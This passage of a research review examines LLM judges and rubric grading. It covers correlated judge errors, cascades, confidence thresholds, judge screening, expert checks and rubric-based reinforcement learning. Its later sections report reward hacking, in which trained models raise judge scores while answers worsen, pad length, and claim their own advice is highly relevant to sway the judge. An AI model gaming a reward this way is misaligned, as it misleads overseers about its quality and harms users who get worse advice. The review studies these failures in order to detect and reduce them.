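Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a second judge would catch Jev's most confident errors, taking the top 12 from each of the seven datasets with ordered levels, 84 in total. The three LLM judges had given 252 verdicts on the same pairs, and 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

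Judges that make their mistakes independently will still repeat some of each other's errors. Two strict judges, for example, will often give the same low grade. To estimate how much repetition to expect, the researchers measured how often each LLM judge gave that wrong grade to other answers with the same criterion and human grade. On this basis, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to repeat Jev's answer. For the Decider's 84 most confident errors, the LLM judges repeated the wrong grade 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%.

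On 76 of Jev's 84 errors, all three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev. Correlated errors like these make agreement between judges much less reassuring. A developer who sent only disagreements to an expert would have caught eight of the 84 errors.

Some of these errors may not be the judges' fault. Of the 72 from datasets with several raters per answer, 62 were on answers the raters disagreed about. The criterion may have pointed to one grade while the raters' average fell on another. But this doesn't explain the errors on HealthBench, where the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors by Jev that the researchers selected separately. The LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would have been expected.

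The Decider's errors on essays were an exception. The LLM judges repeated its wrong grade in only 16 of 36 verdicts, slightly fewer than expected, but the other 20 were even further from the raters' grade. Disagreement would have revealed that something was wrong with these grades, but the LLM judges' majority verdict would not have corrected them.

LLM judges set to high reasoning effort still repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors. The researchers also tried a higher-priced model from each company (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro). These repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's, still far more than the roughly 50% expected. This is weaker evidence about capability than it seems, because the Google and DeepSeek models were older than the cheaper ones they replaced, and the researchers tested no flagship model. However, Rao and Callison-Burch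 cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Nobody knows why the errors are so similar. Models trained on similar data may learn the same patterns, and the Decider's training data included examples labelled by another OpenAI model. The judges also all use the same criteria, so an omission in the criteria would affect them all.

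### Why adding a judge gained so little

A cascade uses a cheap judge first and sends its less confident verdicts to a second judge. The cheap judge's confident verdicts stand. Since the second judge decides all the referred answers anyway, a cascade can be more accurate than the second judge alone only because of the verdicts that the first judge keeps:

gain over the second judge = share of verdicts kept × (first judge's accuracy on them − second judge's accuracy on them)

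This can mislead a developer. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, which contains chatbot replies, Jev kept 301 verdicts and referred 51 to Gemini. Among the referred verdicts, Gemini was right and Jev wrong 16 times, while the reverse happened once. Gemini would have graded those 51 equally well without Jev, so this gain over Jev doesn't show that the cascade is better than Gemini alone. On the 301 verdicts Jev kept, it was right 54.5% of the time, and Gemini would have been right 56.1% of the time. The cascade was therefore less accurate overall than Gemini alone (52.8% versus 54.3%).

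The researchers replayed cascades like this on all nine datasets. When they chose the confidence threshold on half the answers and tested it on the other half, a cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. On six of the nine datasets, the cascade did worse than that judge. They also chose the threshold on the same answers they tested it on, which makes a cascade look better than it is. Even then, with the cheaper LLM judges, the gain never exceeded 2.7 points for cascades starting with Jev or 1.7 for those starting with the Decider. With the higher-priced models as second judges, no cascade beat the best single judge of either price range by more than 1.7 points.

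On seven of the nine datasets, a cascade starting with Jev roughly matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. The savings are useful to a developer who is already satisfied with the LLM judge, but the cascade doesn't catch mistakes that Jev and the LLM judge both make.

A panel of the three LLM judges, using their middle grade or their majority verdict on yes-or-no criteria, was never significantly more accurate than the best judge alone. On the essays it was 12.8 points less accurate, because two weaker judges outvoted Gemini. The panel also gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of the 84 confident errors.

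Jev and the three LLM judges all gave the wrong grade on the same 64% of essays, so no voting rule could have been right on more than 36%. The human raters agreed with each other on 51.4%.

### Essay grades that were too low

The essay results give the best clue to what the judges were missing. None of the LLM judges put more than 4.2% of grades in the top two levels, and Jev used those levels just as rarely. The raters' share was 36.3%, but rounding exaggerates the difference, because Rao and Callison-Burch averaged two ratings and rounded halves up. In the individual ratings the share was 25.4%, still about six times the highest share for any LLM judge.

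Jev put the essays in roughly the right order. Its grades correlated with the raters' average about as well as one rater's grades did with the other's. But Jev's grades were too low, and adding one level to each would have raised its accuracy from 13.4% to 50.4%.

An unstated convention among the raters could explain this. They had been trained, and the essays came from English learners in grades 8 to 12. The grammar criterion separates the levels by whether errors occur "throughout" or are "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no". How many errors count as "some" depends on what the grader is used to reading. The judges had only these words and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility", so they may have compared the essays with a native speaker's writing.

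The judges' results on different qualities fit this explanation. Jev and the LLM judges matched the raters on at most 19% of grammar grades, but on 36% to 45% of cohesion grades, about as often as the raters matched each other. The cohesion levels mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional words.

Judges graded how interesting replies were in two collections of chatbot dialogue, using the same criterion for both. Their grades were about 0.7 to 1 level below the raters' in the first collection but at most 0.3 levels below in the second, perhaps because the raters compared each reply with others in the same collection. Adding a level to the judges' grades improved them in the first collection but made them worse in the second, so a correction that works for one set of answers may not work for another.

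Some conventions that the researchers suggest may be mistakes by the raters. In one dataset, two of three raters graded an answer "entirely accurate" even though it included the false claim that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. All the judges graded it lower, and Gemini identified the false claim. If a developer treated the raters' leniency as a convention and added it to the prompt, the judge would accept false statements.

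The explanation is still exploratory. It came from the same errors it explains, so it naturally fits them, and no experiment changed what the judges read. The judges may instead all tend to avoid giving top grades, or penalise small errors more than people do.

The Decider's success on the essays is still hard to reconcile with the explanation, because nothing in its published training data shows where it could have learned the raters' habits. But it differed from the raters in the same direction as the LLM judges on four of the seven suspected conventions, so whatever affects those judges can affect it too.

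The researchers propose several experiments that could settle the question:

- give the judges example essays for each level
- rewrite the grammar levels to name features a reader can observe, and remove the phrase about native-like writing
- give the judges the original instructions to raters instead of the researchers' versions of the criteria
- give the same criteria to people without training as raters.

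The test with untrained people would probably be the most informative. If they also grade the essays too low, the criteria leave out something the trained raters knew. If they grade like the trained raters, the problem is more likely in the models. Example essays might make the judges' grades more accurate in either case, since the examples could supply a missing convention or correct a tendency to grade harshly.

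### A confidence threshold with a guarantee

A developer who uses a confidence score must decide how confident the judge has to be before accepting its verdict. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use examples graded by people to set this threshold so that it guarantees a level of agreement with people.

The judges compare two answers, and a verdict is correct if it picks the answer most people prefer. The user sets a target for agreement, such as 90%, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.

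1. People grade a set of examples, usually about 500, and the judge grades the same ones with a confidence score for each.
2. Starting with a very high threshold, the program counts how many examples the judge would keep and how many of those verdicts disagree with people.
3. From these counts it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. The limit is higher than the observed rate, to allow for a lucky sample.
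4. If the limit is within the target, the program lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation. It stops when the limit first exceeds the target, and uses the last threshold that passed.

For a threshold λ, a permitted disagreement rate α and a risk δ, the guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples. An invented case with α and δ both at 10% shows why the upper limit matters.

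| Threshold | Examples kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | about 6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 6 | 5% | about 9% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 200 | 16 | 8% | about 11% | Fail |

The program would use 0.90. At 0.80 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate could easily be higher. Jung and colleagues tested the simpler approach of trusting the observed rate. With GPT-4 as the judge, that approach met the target in only about half of their trials.

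The guarantee is more useful when the judge can keep more of its verdicts, which depends on how good its confidence score is. GPT-4 was overconfident when the researchers used the probability it gave to its own verdict as the score. They got better scores by having the model simulate several people, prompting it separately with examples of each person's choices and averaging the results. Confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. On one set of chat answers, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.22 to 0.10.

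The full system starts with a small model and passes a comparison to a stronger one whenever the current model's confidence is below its own threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. On a set of general chat comparisons, GPT-4 alone matched people's judgments about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of trials, consistent with the 10% risk setting, which guarantees at least 90%.

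This is consistent with the small gains that Rao and Callison-Burch found from cascades. Their cascades had to grade nearly everything, whereas Jung and colleagues raised agreement by leaving out more than a third of the comparisons, which someone still has to grade. The method left out sensible ones, since people agreed less with each other on those than on the rest.

Labelled examples can also show that a confidence score isn't working. When Jev judged the essays, only 14.5% of its most confident quarter of verdicts were right. With any reasonable target, the method would almost certainly have found no acceptable threshold and sent all the essays to people.

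### Why the guarantee can lapse

The guarantee covers the average across all the verdicts the judge keeps. With a 90% target, the judge could be wrong on every unusual answer it keeps, as long as these make up less than a tenth of the kept verdicts and it does well on the rest. A developer who needs a guarantee for unusual answers has to collect enough labelled examples of them and set a separate threshold for them. Even if the judge agrees with people on every example, a 90% target at a 10% risk requires at least 22 examples above the threshold.

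The proof also assumes that new answers come from the same source as the labelled examples. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of the familiar answers it keeps and 50% of the unusual ones. If 2% of the answers it keeps are unusual, overall agreement is 94%. If a new system raises that share to 20%, agreement falls to 86% with the same judge and threshold. The developer might get no warning, because the judge's confidence on those answers could be as high as before.

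Jung and colleagues tested the system on answers from different language models than the ones that wrote the labelled examples. It still met its target in more than 90% of trials, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts. So a threshold can still work even when the proof no longer supports it. But the test kept the same general kind of chat questions, so it doesn't show what would happen if a judge with a threshold set on routine medical questions started grading answers about rare diseases.

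Changing the judge prompt has a similar effect, because a threshold that was right for the old judge may not suit the new one. The labelled examples can also become outdated through criteria drift, where graders change their criteria as they see more outputs.

### Screening judges without expert grades

Labelling examples requires experts, and some developers have none available when they choose a judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues propose narrowing down the candidate judges before any expert grades an answer. They tried this on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Two small models, each trained on three different amounts of data, made six versions of the coach. Each version answered 200 scenarios, for 1,200 responses in total. Five LLM judges scored the responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and hallucination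 (claims the model made up).

The procedure has six stages. The researchers first decide what to measure, then check for missing, invalid or constant scores. In the third stage, three judges small enough to run locally must agree with two large commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on how to rank the responses about as closely as those two agree with each other. In the fourth, the researchers check for favouritism towards related models, and in the fifth, they check whether the choice between the two coaches depends on the judge. In the last stage, which the researchers haven't carried out, experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores.

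The screening caught some obvious faults. One of the coaches sometimes produced repeated or unrelated text until it reached its length limit. Four judges gave these responses much lower scores for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B scored them 0.98, almost the same as normal responses. Granite also failed the similarity test on six of the seven qualities, so the researchers dropped it. They kept Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, each of which passed the test on six.

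Passing doesn't mean much on some qualities, because the two commercial judges often disagreed. They gave the same safety score to only 53.5% of responses, and their safety rankings had a correlation of 0.34. Noisy data also make the rule easier to pass. Gemma passed on relevance with a correlation 0.16 below the standard, because the margin of error around that difference included zero. By contrast, noise makes a judge less likely to pass the alternative annotator test that Calderon and colleagues designed.

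A more serious problem, as DeShong and colleagues say, is that a judge can be similar to other judges and still be inaccurate. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human grades. On the essays, a screen for similarity could have favoured the judges that graded too low and counted against the Decider, whose grades were closest to the raters'.

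The hallucination results show why someone has to check the cases where judges disagree. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses that none of the other four judges flagged. It may have flagged responses too readily, or it may have caught hallucinations that the others missed. A majority vote would discard all 39 flags without anyone learning whether they were correct. DeShong and colleagues plan to include these responses in the expert review.

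Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the scenarios and reference answers, and experts had not checked those either. The study therefore shows that the procedure can remove a judge that fails to detect gibberish, but it doesn't show that the remaining judges can grade dental advice.

### Which verdicts experts should check

These findings suggest that experts should check answers on which the judges disagree or have low confidence. Checking only those answers will miss the mistakes that all the judges make confidently, so experts should also check some unusual answers and a random sample of the rest. They should grade all of these without seeing the judge's verdict.

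Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 answers, and experts check 100 from each of three groups that don't overlap.

| Group | Answers | Errors in the 100 checked | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual answers | 500 | 40 | 200 |
| Other answers with low confidence or disagreement | 1,000 | 30 | 300 |
| All remaining answers | 8,500 | 4 | 340 |

The estimated error rate is (200 + 300 + 340) ÷ 10,000 = 8.4%. Dividing the 74 errors by the 300 checked answers would give 25%, which is too high because the experts checked a much larger share of the difficult answers. The remaining answers have the lowest error rate but the most errors, and their estimate is the least certain. Four errors in 100 checked answers are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, or roughly 90 to 840 errors, so any extra expert time should go to these answers first.

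The developer can find unusual answers by looking for those that differ in substance from the reference answer or use a method the prompt doesn't mention. A language model can help with the search, as long as it only looks for differences and doesn't decide whether the answer is right. It will miss some unusual answers, which is another reason to sample the remaining answers at random.

Even a small random sample can reveal a grading habit that judges share. Among 50 of the essay grades, the raters would probably have put about 18 in the top two levels and the judges no more than about two. That gap is visible without a confidence score or a second judge. One of the first checks should therefore be to compare how often experts and the judge use each grade, separately for each criterion.

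At least two experts should grade each answer the judge seems to have misgraded. If they disagree, the developer should record the answer as contested rather than as a judge error. Even if they agree, someone should look up any disputed fact, or an oversight like the one about the SD card could end up in the prompt.

### When to revise the prompt and regrade

One wrong verdict usually justifies correcting that grade but not revising the prompt. A revision is worthwhile when the same kind of mistake recurs, the experts agree on the right grade, and they can state what the judge was missing. Errors that nearly all go in one direction are a good sign that the prompt is missing a convention. On the essays, for example, 99.5% of Jev's errors were below the raters' grade. If the errors on a criterion go both ways, the judge more likely lacks knowledge or applies the criterion inconsistently.

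The developer should test the new prompt on answers that weren't used to revise it, including some that the judge used to grade correctly. An instruction to accept alternative methods may fix several false rejections but also make the judge accept wrong answers it used to catch. If the judge still makes the mistake even with the relevant information in its prompt, the developer can try a stronger model or always send that kind of answer to experts.

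Once a revised prompt passes, the judge should regrade every answer whose score the developer wants to compare, including those from earlier systems. Otherwise a new system may seem better only because the prompt became more lenient. The experts' grades can stay as they are unless their own standards have changed, so regrading mainly takes computer time. The developer also needs to reset any confidence threshold using the new judge's scores.

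The developer also needs to repeat the checks when adding a new type of question, testing a system that answers differently from earlier ones, or changing the judge model. The model can also change without the developer doing anything. Most of the model names that Rao and Callison-Burch used did not specify a fixed version, so the same request may return a different verdict later. Regularly running the judge on a few hundred expert-graded answers would detect a large change in its verdicts on answers like these, but only new expert grades can show how it handles other kinds.

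## What changes when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts

A developer can also use a judge's scores to train the model that wrote the answers. A wrong verdict then changes what the model writes later, as well as how good it appears to be.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method works well for mathematics and code, where software can check the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to medical and scientific questions by using rubric scores as the reward.

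1. A strong language model reads a reference answer to each training question and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the question.
3. GPT-4o-mini judges each answer, which receives a reward between 0 and 1. In one version a program adds up the weights of the criteria met. In another the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating.
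4. The program compares each answer with the other 15 by calculating its advantage, (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
5. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then moves on to other questions.

On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, a model trained on single ratings based on rubrics scored 35.9%. The score was 31.7% when the ratings were based on a reference answer and 23.9% when they used neither. GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so part of the benefit may have come from learning to produce answers that it rates highly. But rubric training also beat training on plain ratings by up to 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose scoring depends little on a judge.

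### What a gap in the rubric teaches

Suppose a rubric for the chicken question awards 4 points for stating 165°F, 3 for measuring the thickest part, 2 for advice on washing hands and surfaces, and 1 for letting the meat rest. The model writes four answers.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives 165°F in the thickest part and stops there | 0.7 | −0.17 |
| 2. Adds advice on washing and resting | 1.0 | +0.87 |
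| 3. Adds the same advice and a false claim that clear juices prove the meat is safe | 1.0 | +0.87 |
| 4. Correctly recommends ten minutes at 145°F in the thickest part | 0.3 | −1.57 |

If the developer is only measuring quality, someone can later correct the wrong scores for answers 3 and 4. Training on those scores makes the false claim more common and the holding time rarer. If one answer in five recommended a holding time and each training step cut the odds of that by 5%, only about one in 680 would do so after 100 steps. The judge would then make fewer false rejections, but only because the model had almost stopped writing the answers that the judge wrongly rejects. Someone who checked only the later answers could conclude that the rubric was fine.

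Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If three answers score 0.9 and a fourth scores 1.0 because it mentions resting the meat, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, twice that of answer 2 in the table.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Reward hacking is when a model raises its training score while moving away from what the developer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's gaps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the verdicts.

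At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had started to mark as met. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of these verdicts that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so the stronger judge prevented much of this problem.

Training under a stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Three checking models compared answers from the original model and the one trained under the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

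About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than to list all the ways it could mislead. They didn't test rubrics with more penalties, so they haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal after training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results on HealthBench. The trained model's score on question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets, so expert-written criteria don't by themselves prevent this reversal. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria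 for the case. One of those criteria required the model not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

The decline can begin partway through training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions every 20 steps. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. If Claude had only been stricter by a fixed amount, both scores would have kept rising.

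Late in training, the answers also became more uniform and template-like. Yang and colleagues reduced both problems by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, which raised the average score Claude gave this model late in training by up to 2 points. The loss of variety is consistent with false rejections teaching a model to avoid valid alternatives, but the lost answers may not have been good ones. Researchers could test this directly on problems with several valid methods, such as proving that n³ − n is divisible by 6. They would train one copy of a model with a rubric for a single method and another with a rubric that accepts any sound proof, then count the methods each copy still uses.

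In all three studies the stricter graders were also language models, and such graders can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90.3%. On medical answers, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons, so the medical result is more convincing. Blind grading by physicians would be better evidence than either judge's verdicts.

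### Missing criteria or the way points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to adding up points rather than to missing criteria. As Sadler noted about essay marks, points on one criterion can make up for points lost on another, so a model in training can skip the decision that matters and still collect points for routine advice. Before training the model, the researchers tested this by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

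They then trained the model with the same criteria, word for word, but combined the verdicts differently.

| Training reward | Score on the consensus criteria |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Same sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that earn points only if the answer meets all of them | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 |

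Changing the arithmetic recovered a third or more of the 28-point loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. Most of the loss remained, so missing criteria may also matter. The researchers' method also adds a condition to each group of criteria that voids the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The original rubrics lacked these conditions, and removing them from the method lowered the score by 2.3 points. In the chicken example, grouping the four criteria wouldn't help, because none of them concerns the false claim about clear juices.

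Training on summed rubrics can make answers better as well as worse. In the same study, it raised the equivalent score for writing tasks by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained writer almost every time when judging without a rubric. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Results on multiple-choice tests were mixed, with Qwen3-4B gaining 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond and losing 2.6 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

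### Adding criteria during training

Developers can try to fix a rubric before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. But some faults appear only once a model has learned to exploit the rubric. For example, models have learned to call their own advice highly relevant, which can persuade a judge that it is. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding criteria at every training step.

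1. The current model writes eight answers to a question, and an earlier version of it writes another eight.
2. The program pairs them up. For each pair, o3-mini looks for differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. A language model merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current model's answers on the original and new criteria together, and the program updates the model.
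5. At the next step, the process starts again from the human-written rubric.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the added criteria. The table shows the version that used the model from the previous step for comparison.

| Test | Human-written rubrics only | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, human-written criteria | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Expert science and mathematics questions, human-written criteria | 39.2 | 41.5 |
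| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| AlpacaEval, share of comparisons won | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length | 28.0 | 30.4 |

The first two rows are the most relevant here. The test rubrics contained only criteria written by people, so some of o3-mini's additions must have encouraged things people also value. The largest gain, on AlpacaEval's chat questions, shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 when adjusted for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers.

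*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations.

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write initial criteria, which stay in place throughout.
2. During training, the model researches the question and writes several answers.
3. GPT-4.1 reads these answers, the material the model found and the existing criteria. It then writes new criteria that reward strengths or useful discoveries and penalise common faults.
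4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on all the criteria, and the program updates the model.
5. The program drops any added criterion on which every answer got the same score. From the rest, it keeps a limited number whose scores varied most.

In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. The rubric started with one criterion, about citing the first paper on the topic. Some answers strangely contained Python code, so GPT-4.1 added a penalty for it, and the code became less common. The researchers had deliberately started with a poor rubric, so the example shows how the method works more than how much it helps.

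In the main experiment, the evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the initial search-based criteria alone, and the gap widened as training went on. Search also helped in a separate comparison of fixed rubrics, where rubrics based on a web search led to an average of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for rubrics a model wrote from memory.

### Whether a model notices what an expert would

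Both methods write criteria after seeing answers, which addresses part of the objection that nobody can complete the list beforehand. Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. They show that

error in the training direction ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

where S depends on the model and not on the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that a complete set of true criteria exists, which is what supporters of the objection deny for open-ended tasks. It also doesn't account for new criteria that are wrong.

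One of Rezaei and colleagues' own examples shows how that could happen. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. They say the rubric overlooks a desirable addition, that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so rewarding that statement would teach the model a mistake that a chemist would probably catch. The LLMs in Szymanski and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, tending to turn whatever they had just read into criteria.

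Comparing answers also can't reveal a fault they all share. If no answer warns that an antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, o3-mini has no difference to find, and it is instructed not to add criteria from its own knowledge. DR Tulu's rubric writer can use facts from the model's searches. But if every answer fails a new criterion, the program drops that criterion, so it can't be used to reward the first answer that gets the point right unless GPT-4.1 proposes it again.

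People whose criteria drift sometimes relax a requirement, as two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did with proper nouns. But these two methods leave the original criteria in place. In the chicken example, an answer that gave a holding time instead of 165°F would still lose the 4 points for that temperature, and a new criterion could only compensate by awarding points elsewhere.

Experts could review only some of the additions. Rezaei and colleagues' expert dataset has 1,864 training questions, so if o3-mini wrote about eight new criteria per question on each of three passes through the data, it would write roughly 45,000. Experts could read the criteria that recur across many questions and a random sample of the rest. They could also pause training occasionally to grade some answers without seeing any rubric. Comparing a model trained this way with one trained on unreviewed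 additions would show how much the experts' knowledge still adds.
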